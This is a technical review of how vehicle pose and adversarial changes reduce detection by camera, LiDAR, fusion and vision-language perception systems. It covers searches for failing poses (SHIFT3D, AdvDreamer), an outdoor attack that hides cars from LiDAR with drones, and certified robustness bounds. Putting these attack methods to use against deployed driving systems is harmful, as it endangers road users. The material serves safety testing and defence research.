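*GA-EIRFS* (2026) gives a reason to treat rarity and poor visibility as separate problems. It compares how often ten classes of object appear in LiDAR training data with a score for how well the LiDAR points reveal their shape, and finds a rank correlation of only 0.16. With a correlation this weak, counting examples won't identify the objects that are hard to observe, though ten classes are too few to rule out a real link.

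### A single camera leaves depth ambiguous

An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ has an image height of

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The image gives $h$ but neither $H$ nor $Z$, so a car 1.5 metres tall at 30 metres has the same image height as a van 2 metres tall at 40. A network has to settle the matter from what it has learned about the sizes of vehicles, or from other cues such as where the wheels meet the road.

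Unusual poses interfere with these cues. If a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall lies on its side 30 metres away, it stands 1.8 metres high. Software that assumes the usual height would place it at 25 metres. Yaw causes a similar confusion with width, because a car seen from behind at 20 metres is as wide in the image as one turned by 20° at 36 metres. The second car's height in the image is much smaller, but a network can use this difference only if it has learned how height and width vary with pose.

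Camera-based distance estimates also become less precise farther away, a problem LiDAR avoids. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a one-pixel error in the image height of a 1.5-metre-tall car shifts the estimated distance by about 0.4 metres at 30 metres and 1.6 metres at 60.

### Grids, templates and heading bins

Many LiDAR detectors first divide the space around the ego vehicle into a grid aligned with it. One version of the detector that Yin and colleagues built uses cells 0.32 metres square, so a car aligned with the grid covers a block of about 14 by 6 cells. If the car turns by 45°, its edges look stepped in the grid. The networks that process these grids usually apply the same filters at every position, which lets them recognise a pattern that has shifted, but they must learn from examples to recognise one that has rotated.

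Template boxes, which engineers call anchors, also bias detectors toward aligned vehicles. Mao and colleagues describe how a detector places anchors at each grid cell and learns from those that overlap a real object well. In the comparison above, every cell had one anchor at 0° and another at 90°. An anchor counted as a match for a vehicle if their IoU was at least 0.55, and as background if it was below 0.4.

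An anchor with exactly the right size and centre for a 4.5 by 1.8 metre car has a true IoU of 0.72 with the car when their headings differ by 15°. At 45° the IoU is 0.39, which would make the anchor count as background. Practical software often avoids this, for instance by always keeping the best anchor for each vehicle, but the network still has to learn a much larger correction for a turned car.

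Yin and colleagues built a detector without anchors, called CenterPoint. It detects the centre of each vehicle, which has no orientation, and then estimates the vehicle's size and yaw. On the most turned vehicles it scored 51.6, compared with 45.4 for the anchor-based detector. They call this evidence convincing, but CenterPoint did slightly worse than the anchor-based detector in the middle band, and it still scored 16 points lower on the most turned vehicles than on aligned ones. Anchors therefore seem to cause only part of the weakness.

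Some detectors divide heading into bins instead. *Anchor-free 3D Single Stage Detector with Mask-Guided Attention for Point Cloud* (2021) splits the full circle into bins, chooses one, and then estimates a correction within it. If the bins are 30° wide and centred on 0°, 30° and so on, a car at 16° belongs to the second bin, with a correction of −14°. If the network scores the first bin slightly higher but applies the same correction, its estimate is −14°, which is off by 30°. Estimating a separate correction for each bin can reduce such errors. CenterPoint avoids bins by estimating the sine and cosine of the yaw, which change smoothly around the full circle.

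### What the 2018 rendering study showed

The best-known evidence for pose sensitivity is a 2018 test that predates all of these detectors. Alcorn and colleagues rendered 30 objects, first upright from 36 common viewpoints (12 headings at three distances) and then in random poses. Their classifier, Inception-v3, labelled 83.23% of the upright pictures correctly, slightly better than it did on real ImageNet photographs. For the median object, it labelled only 3.09% of the random-pose pictures correctly.

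Starting from poses that the classifier had got right, they also changed one value at a time, trying 100 random settings and recording the smallest change that caused an error. The median was 10.31° for yaw, 8.02° for pitch and 9.17° for roll. Across random poses, the classifier did far better on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, as one would expect if recognition depends on the visible surface.

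These numbers are easy to overinterpret because most of the random poses had the vehicle tilted or upside down, and every object stood against a plain grey background. The classifier did well on the upright test, which covered every heading, so yaw alone was not the main problem for a vehicle on its wheels. The 10.31° figure is consistent with this because the starting poses came from the random set, where correctly classified poses were in isolated pockets surrounded by misclassified ones.

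The 75.5% transfer rate to YOLOv3 also comes from only 13 objects, because the test was limited to classes that both networks were trained to recognise. Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations for their findings, which may both be true: the training photographs leave out uncommon poses, and the networks are brittle even near familiar poses.

### Which views are hardest for detectors?

In controlled studies of driving scenes, the hardest view varies between networks. Wrenninge and Unger (2018) rendered 25,000 street images for *Synscapes*, each of a different scene, and varied the conditions independently. They could therefore sort cars by direction without also sorting them by weather or traffic density, which is rarely possible with recorded drives.

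In tests, two networks trained on real images recognised cars better from some directions than from others. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel, was trained on the Cityscapes dataset and did clearly better on cars seen from the side than from the front or rear. A detector trained on the KITTI dataset did best on cars facing the ego vehicle, followed by cars facing the same way as the ego vehicle. Beyond 80 metres, the detector was somewhat more reliable on side views. Both networks recognised pedestrians about equally well from every direction.

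The two networks differed in both task and training data, so the experiment can't show which difference changed the ranking. It also grouped vehicles into only four directions, so averaging over a quarter of the circle could hide a bad result at 40°. The networks also performed worse on rendered images than on real ones. The detector's average precision for cars was 0.534 on KITTI but 0.355 on Synscapes.

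Boreiko and colleagues used finer steps and newer networks. Their method, BEV2EGO, lays out cars on an overhead map, calculates the angle from which the camera would see each one, and generates the scene with image models. They made nine versions of each of 1,200 two-car scenes to find errors that persisted when incidental details changed. For each scene, they subtracted the median confidence that a detector gave to a well-placed "car" box from 100%, so a score of 0 is perfect.

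The average score ranged from 8.6 to 49.5 across ten networks. A high benchmark score did not guarantee a good result. Of the five networks in the main comparison, YOLOv5x6 had the best published average precision but scored 31.5, while Faster R-CNN, an older design, scored 11.2.

For SUVs, all but one of the networks scored worst on views from close to the front or rear. This can still fit the training-data explanation, even though drivers see the rear most, because eight of the ten networks learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and not from driving data. The two trained on Cityscapes had very little trouble with SUVs, scoring 4.1 and 5.2 on average. A rear view also covers less of the image than a side view. What counts as an unusual pose depends on the data a network learned from, so a safety engineer can't assume that every detector will be weak at the same headings.

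Boreiko and colleagues compared their generated images with real ones only for occlusion, by sliding one car in front of another in side view. They did not check rotation. An image model also generated each car's unseen sides from a single picture, so some of the errors at particular angles may come from flaws in the generated images.

### Vision-language models

Some newer driving systems build on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, tested whether such models cope with objects in new poses. Their method takes one photograph, cuts out the main object, fills in the background and builds a rough 3D version of the object. It then changes the object's three rotation angles, position in the image and size, and puts it back.

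A search then looks for a range of changes that makes the model's image encoder, which processes pictures, match the object to the wrong description. A second network, trained on 120,000 rated examples, penalises results that look unnatural. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. OpenCLIP had to name the object, and GPT-4o had to answer questions about the picture.

| Images | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | GPT-4o |
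|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 75.4 |
| Random changes | 62.6 | 56.3 |
| Sampled from the worst range found | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| Centre of that range | 18.0 | 50.3 |

Searching for harmful changes, instead of making random ones, made a large difference for OpenCLIP but little for GPT-4o, where random changes already caused about three quarters of the drop in performance. Ruan and colleagues could not search against GPT-4o directly, so they tested it on images that had fooled a different encoder. The result may therefore understate GPT-4o's worst case.

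Part of the drop in accuracy under random changes could come from the image editing rather than the pose. To check this, Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real traffic and household objects in the poses the search had found. OpenCLIP named all the objects correctly in their natural poses, none in the edited images and 51.3% in the video frames. In this test, the unusual poses did reduce accuracy, but only by about half as much as the edited images suggested.

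They also built a benchmark, MM3DTBench, from 215 of the hardest edited and filmed images. Most of the 13 models they tested scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30%. Those models are now several generations old. The benchmark also tests whether a model can identify an object, whereas a driving system has to locate it as well.

### Has the weakness shrunk?

General image recognition has almost certainly improved. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reaches human performance in 2D spatial reasoning and that several leading models perform competitively on driving scenes. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that training a vision-language model on driving data made it better at connecting descriptions to places in an image, and the model's developers think it could also lead to better handling of rare situations.

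Spatial tasks that involve several views or movement have been harder for vision-language models. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) found that models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on static perception but scored at most 70% on combining several views of a scene, compared with over 90% for people. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), models from the GPT-4o period scored between 0.08 and 0.33 out of 1 on estimating direction. Neither result describes the best models of late 2026.

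The closest recent test of vehicle pose is in *LaST-VLA* (2026), whose driving model had to work out yaw angles from images. The published examples show correct answers, but they were selected, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The model's driving failures typically occurred at sharp turns and complex junctions, where it had too little visual information about what lay to the sides.

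Ordinary average precision ignores a reversed heading, so a detector can score well on benchmarks that use it even if it gets headings backwards. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) tests a score that also accounts for the distance a vehicle travels during processing. With a 100-millisecond delay, this score is 1.0 for a moving vehicle if the predicted heading is correct and 0.25 if it is reversed.

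A robotaxi's detector also has to run many times a second on the car's own computers, so it is usually a much smaller network than GPT-6 Astra and may not share its gains. Repeating the comparison by heading on a 2026 detector, with distance and occlusion held equal, would test this directly. Public results of that kind are hard to find, so the size of the remaining weakness in the detectors that cars use is unknown.

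## How are failing poses found, and how much do they reduce detection?

A researcher finds a failing pose by running the detector on many candidate poses and keeping the one with the worst result. Grid search tries poses at regular intervals, random search picks them at random, and gradient search starts from one pose and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that harms detection most. SHIFT3D applied gradient search to cars in LiDAR scans and lowered one detector's average confidence for a coupe from 0.755 to 0.580.

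### Grid, random and gradient search

A grid with $n$ values for each of $d$ parameters contains $n^d$ poses. The grid of 144,000 ground positions and headings described earlier takes two hours to test at 20 frames a second. Adding ten values each for height, pitch and roll would multiply that by 1,000, to 83 days on one computer. That is feasible with enough machines, unlike a grid over every pixel of an image.

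Grid search can still miss a failure. If detection fails only within a 2° band of yaw, a grid that tests a heading every 5° has a 60% chance of missing it. A finer grid still leaves headings untested, which is why Huang and colleagues try to prove a bound over the whole range instead.

Random search has no fixed gaps. If a share $q$ of the allowed poses fail, the chance that $k$ random poses include at least one of them is

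$$P = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

When 1 pose in 1,000 fails, about 3,000 random poses give a 95% chance of finding a failure, and a detector can process them in two and a half minutes. The number of parameters affects the number of poses needed only through $q$. If the failing region covers a tenth of each parameter's range, 1 pose in 1,000 fails with three parameters and 1 in a million with six. With six, the search takes about 42 hours for the same 95% chance.

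Grid and random search need only the detector's output, whereas gradient search needs its weights. One gradient calculation gives the slope for every parameter, so a step takes about as much computation for six parameters as for a quarter of a million. With so few parameters, it is also easy to repeat the search from many starting poses. Forty steps from each of 100 poses take only 4,000 runs of the detector.

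A single gradient search is unreliable, however, perhaps partly because a pose has few parameters. An image can be changed in so many directions that the loss can nearly always rise in one of them. A pose can change in only three or six, and the search stops once the loss falls in all of them, even if a pose with a much higher loss is a few degrees away. In the rotated-photograph experiments, Engstrom and colleagues also found large flat regions on MNIST, where the search had no slope to follow. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most harmful rotations and shifts.

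Gradient search also performed poorly on a newer system. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested an aircraft landing aid that finds the corners of the runway in a camera image and calculates the aircraft's position from them. They rotated the image by up to 30°, as if the aircraft were banking, and counted a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure. Gradient search did no better than random sampling, and it did worse when they also varied the contrast.

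The search method GeoRobust found the most failures. It divides the range of angles into intervals, tests them, and keeps splitting those that could still contain the worst case. Within ten rounds it had ruled out more than 80% of a ±15° range. Its guarantee of eventually finding the worst case assumes that the error changes smoothly with the angle, which is false when the detector suddenly stops detecting the runway. The same assumption would fail if a vehicle detector suddenly stopped detecting a car, so GeoRobust might still find bad poses for cars but could not prove that it had found the worst one.

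### How SHIFT3D works

Chen and colleagues built SHIFT3D at Cruise, then a robotaxi company, to find difficult cases before cars encountered them on the road. The program can change either a car's shape or its pose. A pose search starts with a computer model of a car and a real LiDAR scan from the Waymo Open Dataset.

The car model is a function $g$, defined at every point in space, that is zero on the car's surface, negative inside the car and positive outside. The program places the car 15 to 50 metres from the ego vehicle, facing a random direction. At least 300 laser points must land on the car, so it starts in fairly plain view.

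The program then works out which laser points the new car would have changed. It samples the straight line from the sensor to each point in the recorded scan at least every 10 centimetres. If a sample falls inside the car, the laser would have hit the car first, so the program moves the point to where the line meets the car's surface. This also removes the points behind the car, which a real car would have blocked. The simulation is slightly idealised because it assumes that no pulse gets lost on glass or dark paint. It also leaves out pulses that returned nothing in the original scan, even if the new car would have reflected them.

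Next, the detector processes the altered scan and proposes boxes, each with a confidence score. The program calculates the loss

$$L_{adv} = -\sum_i IoU(y^*, y_i)\, \log(1 - p_i)$$

Here $y^*$ is the inserted car's true box, $y_i$ is a proposed box and $p_i$ is its score. The logarithm makes a high-scoring box count for much more than a low-scoring one, and the IoU weights each box by its overlap with the true box. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the loss. If its score falls to 0.2, it adds only 0.18. A box around a different car has an IoU of 0 and adds nothing. The program minimises this loss because a low value means that the detector gives low scores to the boxes on the car.

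To decide how to move the car, the program needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pose $\theta$:

$$\frac{dL_{adv}}{d\theta} = \sum_i m_i\, \frac{dx_i}{d\theta}\, \frac{dL_{adv}}{dx_i}$$

In this formula $i$ counts laser points, and $m_i$ is 1 for a point on the car and 0 for any other. The last factor is how much the loss changes when point $x_i$ moves, which comes from the detector's weights. The middle factor is how the point moves when the car does. The program found each point by trial and error, a process with no slope to calculate, but the point has to stay on both its laser line and the car's surface. If $k_i$ is its distance along the line, that condition gives

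$$\frac{dk_i}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial g / \partial \theta}{\partial g / \partial k_i}$$

If the car moves 10 centimetres directly away from the sensor, the points on its rear move outward by about the same distance. The gradient does not account for laser beams that will start or stop hitting the car, but the program recalculates all the points after every step.

The program then moves the car a small step against the gradient and, if this takes it outside the allowed range, projects it back in. The car must stay less than 4 metres from its starting point along the ground and can tip by up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) in pitch or roll, but its yaw is unrestricted. The 4-metre limit isn't based on roads or lanes, but keeps the car inside the region where the program recalculates laser points.

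A pose is valid only if the car touches the ground and does not overlap anything in the scan. The ground check relies on a single scan point, so it does not ensure that all four wheels are on the road. After 40 steps, the program keeps the valid pose with the lowest loss.

### What the search did to detection

Chen and colleagues ran the pose search in 500 scenes with each of five car models. Their main detector was PointPillars, a 2019 design that sorts LiDAR points into vertical columns. They varied the detection threshold from 0 to 1, plotted recall at each threshold, and measured the area under the curve. That area has a simple meaning. If $s_i$ is the highest score of any box that counts as car $i$, or 0 if there is no such box, then

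$$\int_0^1 \text{recall}(t)\, dt = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The area is therefore the detector's average confidence in the inserted cars. The table shows this value for PointPillars. The fourth column uses poses found by searching against another detector, SST.

| Car | Original pose | Random pose | Optimised against SST | Optimised against PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 0.755 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.580 |
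| Sports car | 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.574 |
| SUV | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.571 |
| Convertible | 0.681 | 0.611 | 0.601 | 0.489 |
| Beach wagon | 0.779 | 0.713 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

On average, a random move within the allowed range lowered confidence by 0.06 and an optimised move lowered it by 0.17. These averages do not measure how many cars the detector missed. Suppose every coupe started with a confidence of exactly 0.755 and the detection threshold was 0.5. If the average then fell to 0.580, every coupe could have scored 0.580 and still been detected, or two thirds could have dropped to just under 0.5 and been missed while the rest stayed at 0.755.

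Detection in the true worst case within the allowed range may be lower. The random poses show the effect of choosing a pose by chance, but they don't test random search as an alternative, which would have meant trying 40 random poses per scene and keeping the worst. That kind of random search beat gradient search on rotated photographs.

SST is a stronger detector than PointPillars, with an average precision of 75.3 on ordinary Waymo vehicles compared with 61.0. When the researchers searched for failing poses against SST directly, its average confidence over the five cars fell from 0.79 to 0.63. That drop of 0.15 is nearly as large as the one for PointPillars, so SST's better benchmark performance gave little extra protection.

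Chen and colleagues conclude that the poses transfer well between the two detectors, but the table does not support this. Poses optimised against SST reduced PointPillars' average confidence by 0.07, hardly more than random poses did, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing against PointPillars by using them. The evidence is much stronger for altered shapes, because shapes optimised against SST lowered the PointPillars score far more than random shapes did. In Alcorn and colleagues' image tests, most of the bad poses did transfer.

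The cars already faced random directions before the search began, so the baseline includes any general weakness with turned cars. Some of the drop in confidence from that baseline probably comes from poor visibility. Chen and colleagues noticed that detection tended to fail when the search had moved a car close to or partly behind trees, bushes, fences or other vehicles. A planner still needs such cars to be detected, but these failures are weaker evidence of which headings a detector handles badly.

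The experiment used only altered recordings, and nobody tested the failing poses with a real car. Each test used a single scan rather than a series of scans taken as the vehicle approached. The researchers deliberately left out traffic constraints to include rare situations, so a car could be placed where no driver would normally leave one. These choices suit a developer who has the model's weights and wants to find weak points, but they make the results a poor guide to how often such failures happen on the road.

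The researchers also used a loose test for whether the detector had found a car. They counted any box whose centre was within 5 metres of the car's centre, whatever the box's size or heading. A box could therefore count even if it was more than a car's length away or belonged to the car in the next parking space. The scores may understate how often the detector missed the inserted car, and they give almost no information about how accurately it located objects.

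### Did retraining on the hard cases help?

In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues trained PointPillars further on 2,000 scenes containing objects that SHIFT3D generated, then tested it on 500 other scenes. Its average confidence in the difficult objects rose from 0.482 to 0.514, and its performance on ordinary Waymo data stayed about the same.

The pilot probably used altered shapes instead of altered poses. The paper refers only to "objects generated by SHIFT3D", but the pilot's starting score was 0.482. Before retraining, the average over the five cars was 0.457 for optimised shapes, which is much closer to the pilot's score than the 0.572 for optimised poses.

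Even for shapes, the benefit was small. Confidence in unaltered inserted cars also rose, from 0.751 to 0.774, so the gap between ordinary and difficult cars shrank only from 0.269 to 0.260. Most of the gain may have come from training on inserted cars in general. The pilot is weak evidence that training on difficult shapes helps, and probably no evidence about training on difficult poses.

### Moving other objects instead of the car

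In a location-based attack, the attacker leaves the car where it is and places ordinary reflective objects near it. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, looked for places around a vehicle where a few extra laser points would make a detector miss it. A distant car reflects few points, so a few more in the wrong place can distort the outline the detector has learned to recognise.

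The search needs only the detector's output. It tests random sets of positions, keeps the sets that lower the detector's confidence most, and then removes positions that contribute little. On 200 scans from the KITTI driving dataset, the resulting positions hid the target from a detector called PIXOR 93% of the time. A target counted as hidden if no box on it scored at least 0.7, so software with a lower threshold would still have detected some of these cars. Against three other detectors, the success rate was between 71% and 89%.

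Zhu and colleagues also tested the method outdoors, with a real LiDAR mounted on a car and two small drones as the objects. In two locations, they drove towards the target vehicle from behind and from either side, starting 30 metres away and ending at 5 metres. The attack succeeded in 88.5% of 801 scans. The success rate was at least 96% from every direction beyond 20 metres, and about 80% within 10 metres.

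In these tests, the failure lasted for most of an approach because the researchers had searched over recordings from many distances and directions at once. It also did not require precise placement. Moving the objects by up to 40 centimetres made almost no difference in the KITTI tests, whereas the success rate of Tu and colleagues' rooftop attack fell from 77% to 43% when the object was 15 centimetres out of place.

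The failing regions for added objects are therefore wide, but those for a car's own pose may not be. The outdoor tests were also limited, because the ego vehicle moved at about 2 metres a second, the detector used LiDAR alone, and there was no planner that might have braked for the raw laser points. Not all clutter hides cars, since extra points in the least harmful places slightly raised the detector's confidence.

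### Are newer LiDAR detectors sturdier?

PointPillars and PIXOR are old designs, and newer detectors score much higher on benchmarks. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) compared two older detectors with two newer ones to test whether the newer ones also better resist attacks that shift, add or remove laser points. Two of the four detectors group points into vertical columns (pillars), and the other two into small 3D cells (voxels). The table shows the percentage of its average precision for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes.

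| Detector | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, pillars) | 10.0 | 85.4 | 25.9 |
| PillarNeSt (newer, pillars) | 20.2 | 32.2 | 24.6 |
| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 65.5 | 3.9 | 15.1 |
| FocalFormer3D (newer, voxels) | 38.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent models are as vulnerable as their predecessors, but their detailed results are more mixed. PillarNeSt resists added points much better than PointPillars but resists shifted points less well, while FocalFormer3D improves on CenterPoint only for shifted points. PillarNeSt's overall score on unaltered data is nearly double that of PointPillars (66.9 compared with 35.9), but the table shows no consistent improvement of that size under attack. For objects the detectors still found, the attacks disturbed the yaw estimate more than position or size.

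The apparent weakness of voxel detectors to shifted points may depend on the test. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) compared PointPillars with SECOND, an older voxel detector, and found the opposite. After an attack that shifted each point by up to 10 centimetres, SECOND kept 65% of its original score on KITTI and PointPillars kept only 11%. In the other study, PointPillars lost only about a tenth of its precision. The two results can both be right because the datasets and attacks differed, but a safety engineer could not use either to choose a sturdier design.

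Neither study changes the pose of a vehicle. Shifting each laser point separately by a few centimetres roughens a car's surface but does not turn the car. Two other recent papers also leave open how much vehicle pose reduces detection. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains detectors on scans that imitate extreme weather and raises their average precision on corrupted data by about 4 points. *OBJVanish* (2025) includes poses in its search and its outdoor tests, but only those of pedestrians.

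*Eyes All Around* (2026) is closer to the problem because it deals with traffic travelling in many directions. Its detector uses rotation-equivariant features, which change predictably when the whole scan rotates around the LiDAR, so the network does not have to learn every direction separately. This should help it recognise the same view of a car anywhere around the ego vehicle. But rotating the scan changes each car's position and heading together, so the method does not help when a car turns on the spot and exposes a different side to the sensor.

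## Do cameras and LiDAR together resist pose changes, and can that be proved?

Combining a camera with LiDAR helps a detector cope with small turns of the car ahead, at least in simulation. Huang and colleagues turned that car by up to 10° in 62 simulated scenes. Three detectors that use both sensors never lost it, while a camera-only detector lost it in 42% of the scenes and a LiDAR-only detector in 81%. The detectors that use both sensors often failed too when the turns were larger or the distance to the car changed. Huang and colleagues also proved lower limits on performance in some of the scenes, but the proofs hold only under narrow conditions.

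### Why fusion should help, and why pose is a hard test

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out the usual case for sensor fusion in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. The camera supplies the colour and texture that LiDAR largely misses, and LiDAR supplies the depth. The design assumes that at least one sensor will give the correct result. This is reasonable for many faults and attacks, such as a sticker on a car, which changes the image but barely affects the laser points. If each sensor independently missed a vehicle once in 100 encounters, a system that needed only one of them to detect it would miss it once in 10,000.

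A change of pose undermines the independence, because one movement of the vehicle alters the data from every sensor. Let $F_{cam}$ be the set of poses at which detection from the camera fails, and $F_{lidar}$ the same for LiDAR. A perfect fusion system would fail only at poses in both sets,

$$F_{cam} \cap F_{lidar}$$

The risk in ordinary traffic depends on how often vehicles take poses in this overlap, but an attacker needs only one feasible pose within it. Shared training data could make the overlap larger than it would be if camera and LiDAR failures were independent, because a heading that is rare in the images is just as rare in the point clouds recorded with them.

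Real fusion systems can also fail, because they have to work out which sensor to rely on. In *FUSION IS NOT ENOUGH*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked fusion detectors through the camera alone, although designers consider it the less important of the two sensors. Cao and colleagues designed objects that deceive both sensors at once, as did Li, Du and colleagues more recently in *Agent-OBJ* (2026). Those attacks rely on specially made objects, so they don't show whether an ordinary car can cause the same failures just by turning.

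### Turning and moving the car in front

Huang and colleagues tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained each detector on 3,500 frames from one simulated town and then placed a single car ahead of the ego vehicle. MonoCon uses only the camera, and SECOND uses only LiDAR. CLOCs runs a separate detector on each sensor, using SECOND for LiDAR, and merges their candidate boxes. FocalsConv and MVX-Net each combine image and LiDAR data inside one network. The researchers added MVX-Net in the published version of the paper. All five detectors scored 100% before the car turned or moved.

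The attack was a grid search. In each scene, the researchers tried every heading from −30° to 30° in steps of 0.01°. In a separate test, they kept the car facing forward and tried every distance from 10 to 15 metres in steps of a millimetre. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the detector passed at every pose in the range. "Detected" means the detector's confidence stayed above 0.8, and "good box" means the IoU with the true box stayed above 0.5.

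| Detector | Detected, 10° | Good box, 10° | Detected, 30° | Good box, 30° | Detected, 10–15 m | Good box, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 58.1 | 56.5 | 32.3 | 0.0 | 27.4 | 1.6 |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 19.4 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| CLOCs (both) | 100 | 90.3 | 3.2 | 80.6 | 64.5 | 80.6 |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MVX-Net (both) | 100 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 75.8 | 21.0 | 96.8 |

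The 10° results are good evidence that fusion can combine the strengths of two sensors. MonoCon failed in 26 of the 62 scenes and SECOND in 50, so both failed in at least 14, though perhaps at different headings. The fusion detectors still detected the car in all of those. After looking at individual failures, Huang and colleagues suggest that the camera-only detector failed because of puddles or trees similar in colour to the car, and the LiDAR-only detector because of benches or grass close to it. CLOCs did much better in these examples, as one would expect if the two sensors have different weaknesses.

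Of the three fusion detectors, FocalsConv did best at 30°, detecting the car in all but one scene, while CLOCs and MVX-Net each detected it in only two. The ranking changed for distance, where FocalsConv failed in every scene. It passed in 96.8% of scenes up to 12 metres but in none up to 13. Huang and colleagues think FocalsConv may depend heavily on image features, which would make it vulnerable when a movement affects both the image and the point cloud.

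These distances are very short for a driving detector. The researchers set the limit at 15 metres because every detector's performance had dropped sharply by then. Yet even the early LiDAR detector that Sun and colleagues tested did well out to 30 metres on real Waymo data. The distance results probably reflect how these copies were trained and the tiny images they received more than any general weakness of fusion.

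### How much depends on the detection threshold

A confidence threshold of 0.8 is demanding. Sun and colleagues' tracker, for instance, accepts boxes that score 0.2. Huang and colleagues reported results for lower thresholds in an appendix, and they are very different. The next table again gives the percentage of scenes in which the detector passed at every pose.

| Detector | 30°, threshold 0.5 | 30°, threshold 0.2 | 10–15 m, threshold 0.5 | 10–15 m, threshold 0.2 |
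|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 71.0 | 71.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| SECOND | 3.2 | 67.7 | 12.9 | 100 |
| CLOCs | 74.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FocalsConv | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 8.1 |

CLOCs passed in only 3.2% of scenes at a confidence threshold of 0.8 but in all of them at 0.2. Turning the car lowered CLOCs' confidence but did not make it lose the car entirely. A system with the lower threshold would have kept the car on its object list, though it would probably also have listed more phantom objects. SECOND's poor results are also partly due to the high threshold. Within 10°, it passed in every scene at 0.5. At 0.8, its pass rate is 19.4% in the paper's main results but 0% in the appendix, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

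FocalsConv's failure with distance is more serious because it occurs even at the lowest threshold. SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, passed in every scene at that threshold, so adding a camera did not guarantee a result at least as good as LiDAR's. Huang and colleagues conclude that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. Their data support this for CLOCs, but for FocalsConv only when the car turns.

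### A detected car can still have a bad box

Within 15°, FocalsConv detected the car at every heading in every scene, so an evaluation that measured only detection would have given it a perfect score. But every scene had at least one heading at which its box had an IoU of less than 0.5 with the true box.

A 15° heading error alone leaves a 4.5 by 1.8 metre car with an IoU of 0.72, so a detector that ignored the turn would have done better than this. The worst FocalsConv boxes must therefore have been in the wrong place or the wrong size, or had a heading error much larger than the turn. A box with the right size and heading has to be about 0.6 metres off to the side, or 1.5 metres off along the car's length, before its IoU drops to 0.5. Most of the errors were still moderate, since the boxes kept an IoU above 0.3 in 96.8% of scenes.

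SECOND had the opposite problem. Its confidence dropped below 0.8 in most scenes within 10°, but its boxes stayed accurate in 96.8% of them. Confidence therefore did not indicate whether a box was accurate, so a safety engineer has to test the two separately.

### How the certificate works

A grid search tests only some headings, so Huang and colleagues also computed a certified bound for every pose in the range. Their method adapts randomised smoothing, which relies on added noise.

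*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended this idea to rotated and shifted images by adding noise to the angle of rotation. Even this is difficult, because rounding makes the pixels after two small rotations slightly different from those after one large rotation. Turning a car within a scene is harder still, because no simple formula produces the car's hidden side from the original image. Huang and colleagues instead add noise to the pixel values and LiDAR coordinates.

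1. **Add noise.** They take the data for one pose and make 1,000 noisy copies. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ for pixel values and $\sigma_p$ for point coordinates. Both were 0.25 in the rotation tests and 0.5 in the distance tests. They also retrained the detectors on noisy data.
2. **Take the median.** The detector processes every copy, and the middle one of the 1,000 confidence scores becomes the output. This is called median smoothing. A few extreme scores can shift an average a long way but hardly affect a median.
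3. **Split the range into small cells.** They divide the 60° range into 600 cells of 0.1°, or the 5-metre range into 500 cells of a centimetre, and repeat the first two steps at one end of each cell.
4. **Bound the change within each cell.** They estimate the greatest difference between the data at the tested pose and at any other pose in the cell. Call it $M_x$ for the image and $M_p$ for the point cloud.

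These differences determine how far the median could drop between tested poses. Dividing each one by its noise level and combining the two gives the total change in units of noise:

$$c = \sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2}$$

If the output is the $q$-th percentile of the noisy scores, with $q = 0.5$ for the median, then at every other pose in the cell it is at least the $\underline{q}$-th percentile of the scores at the tested pose. The lower percentile is

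$$\underline{q} = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - c)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Suppose that within one cell the image changes by at most 0.15 and the point cloud by at most 0.20. Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.6 and 0.8, so $c = \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1$. For the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, so

$$\underline{q} = \Phi(0 - 1) \approx 0.16$$

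The guaranteed minimum has dropped from the 50th percentile to about the 16th. If the median score at the tested heading is 0.90 and the 16th percentile is 0.82, the median stays at or above 0.82 throughout the cell, so the car passes the 0.8 threshold.

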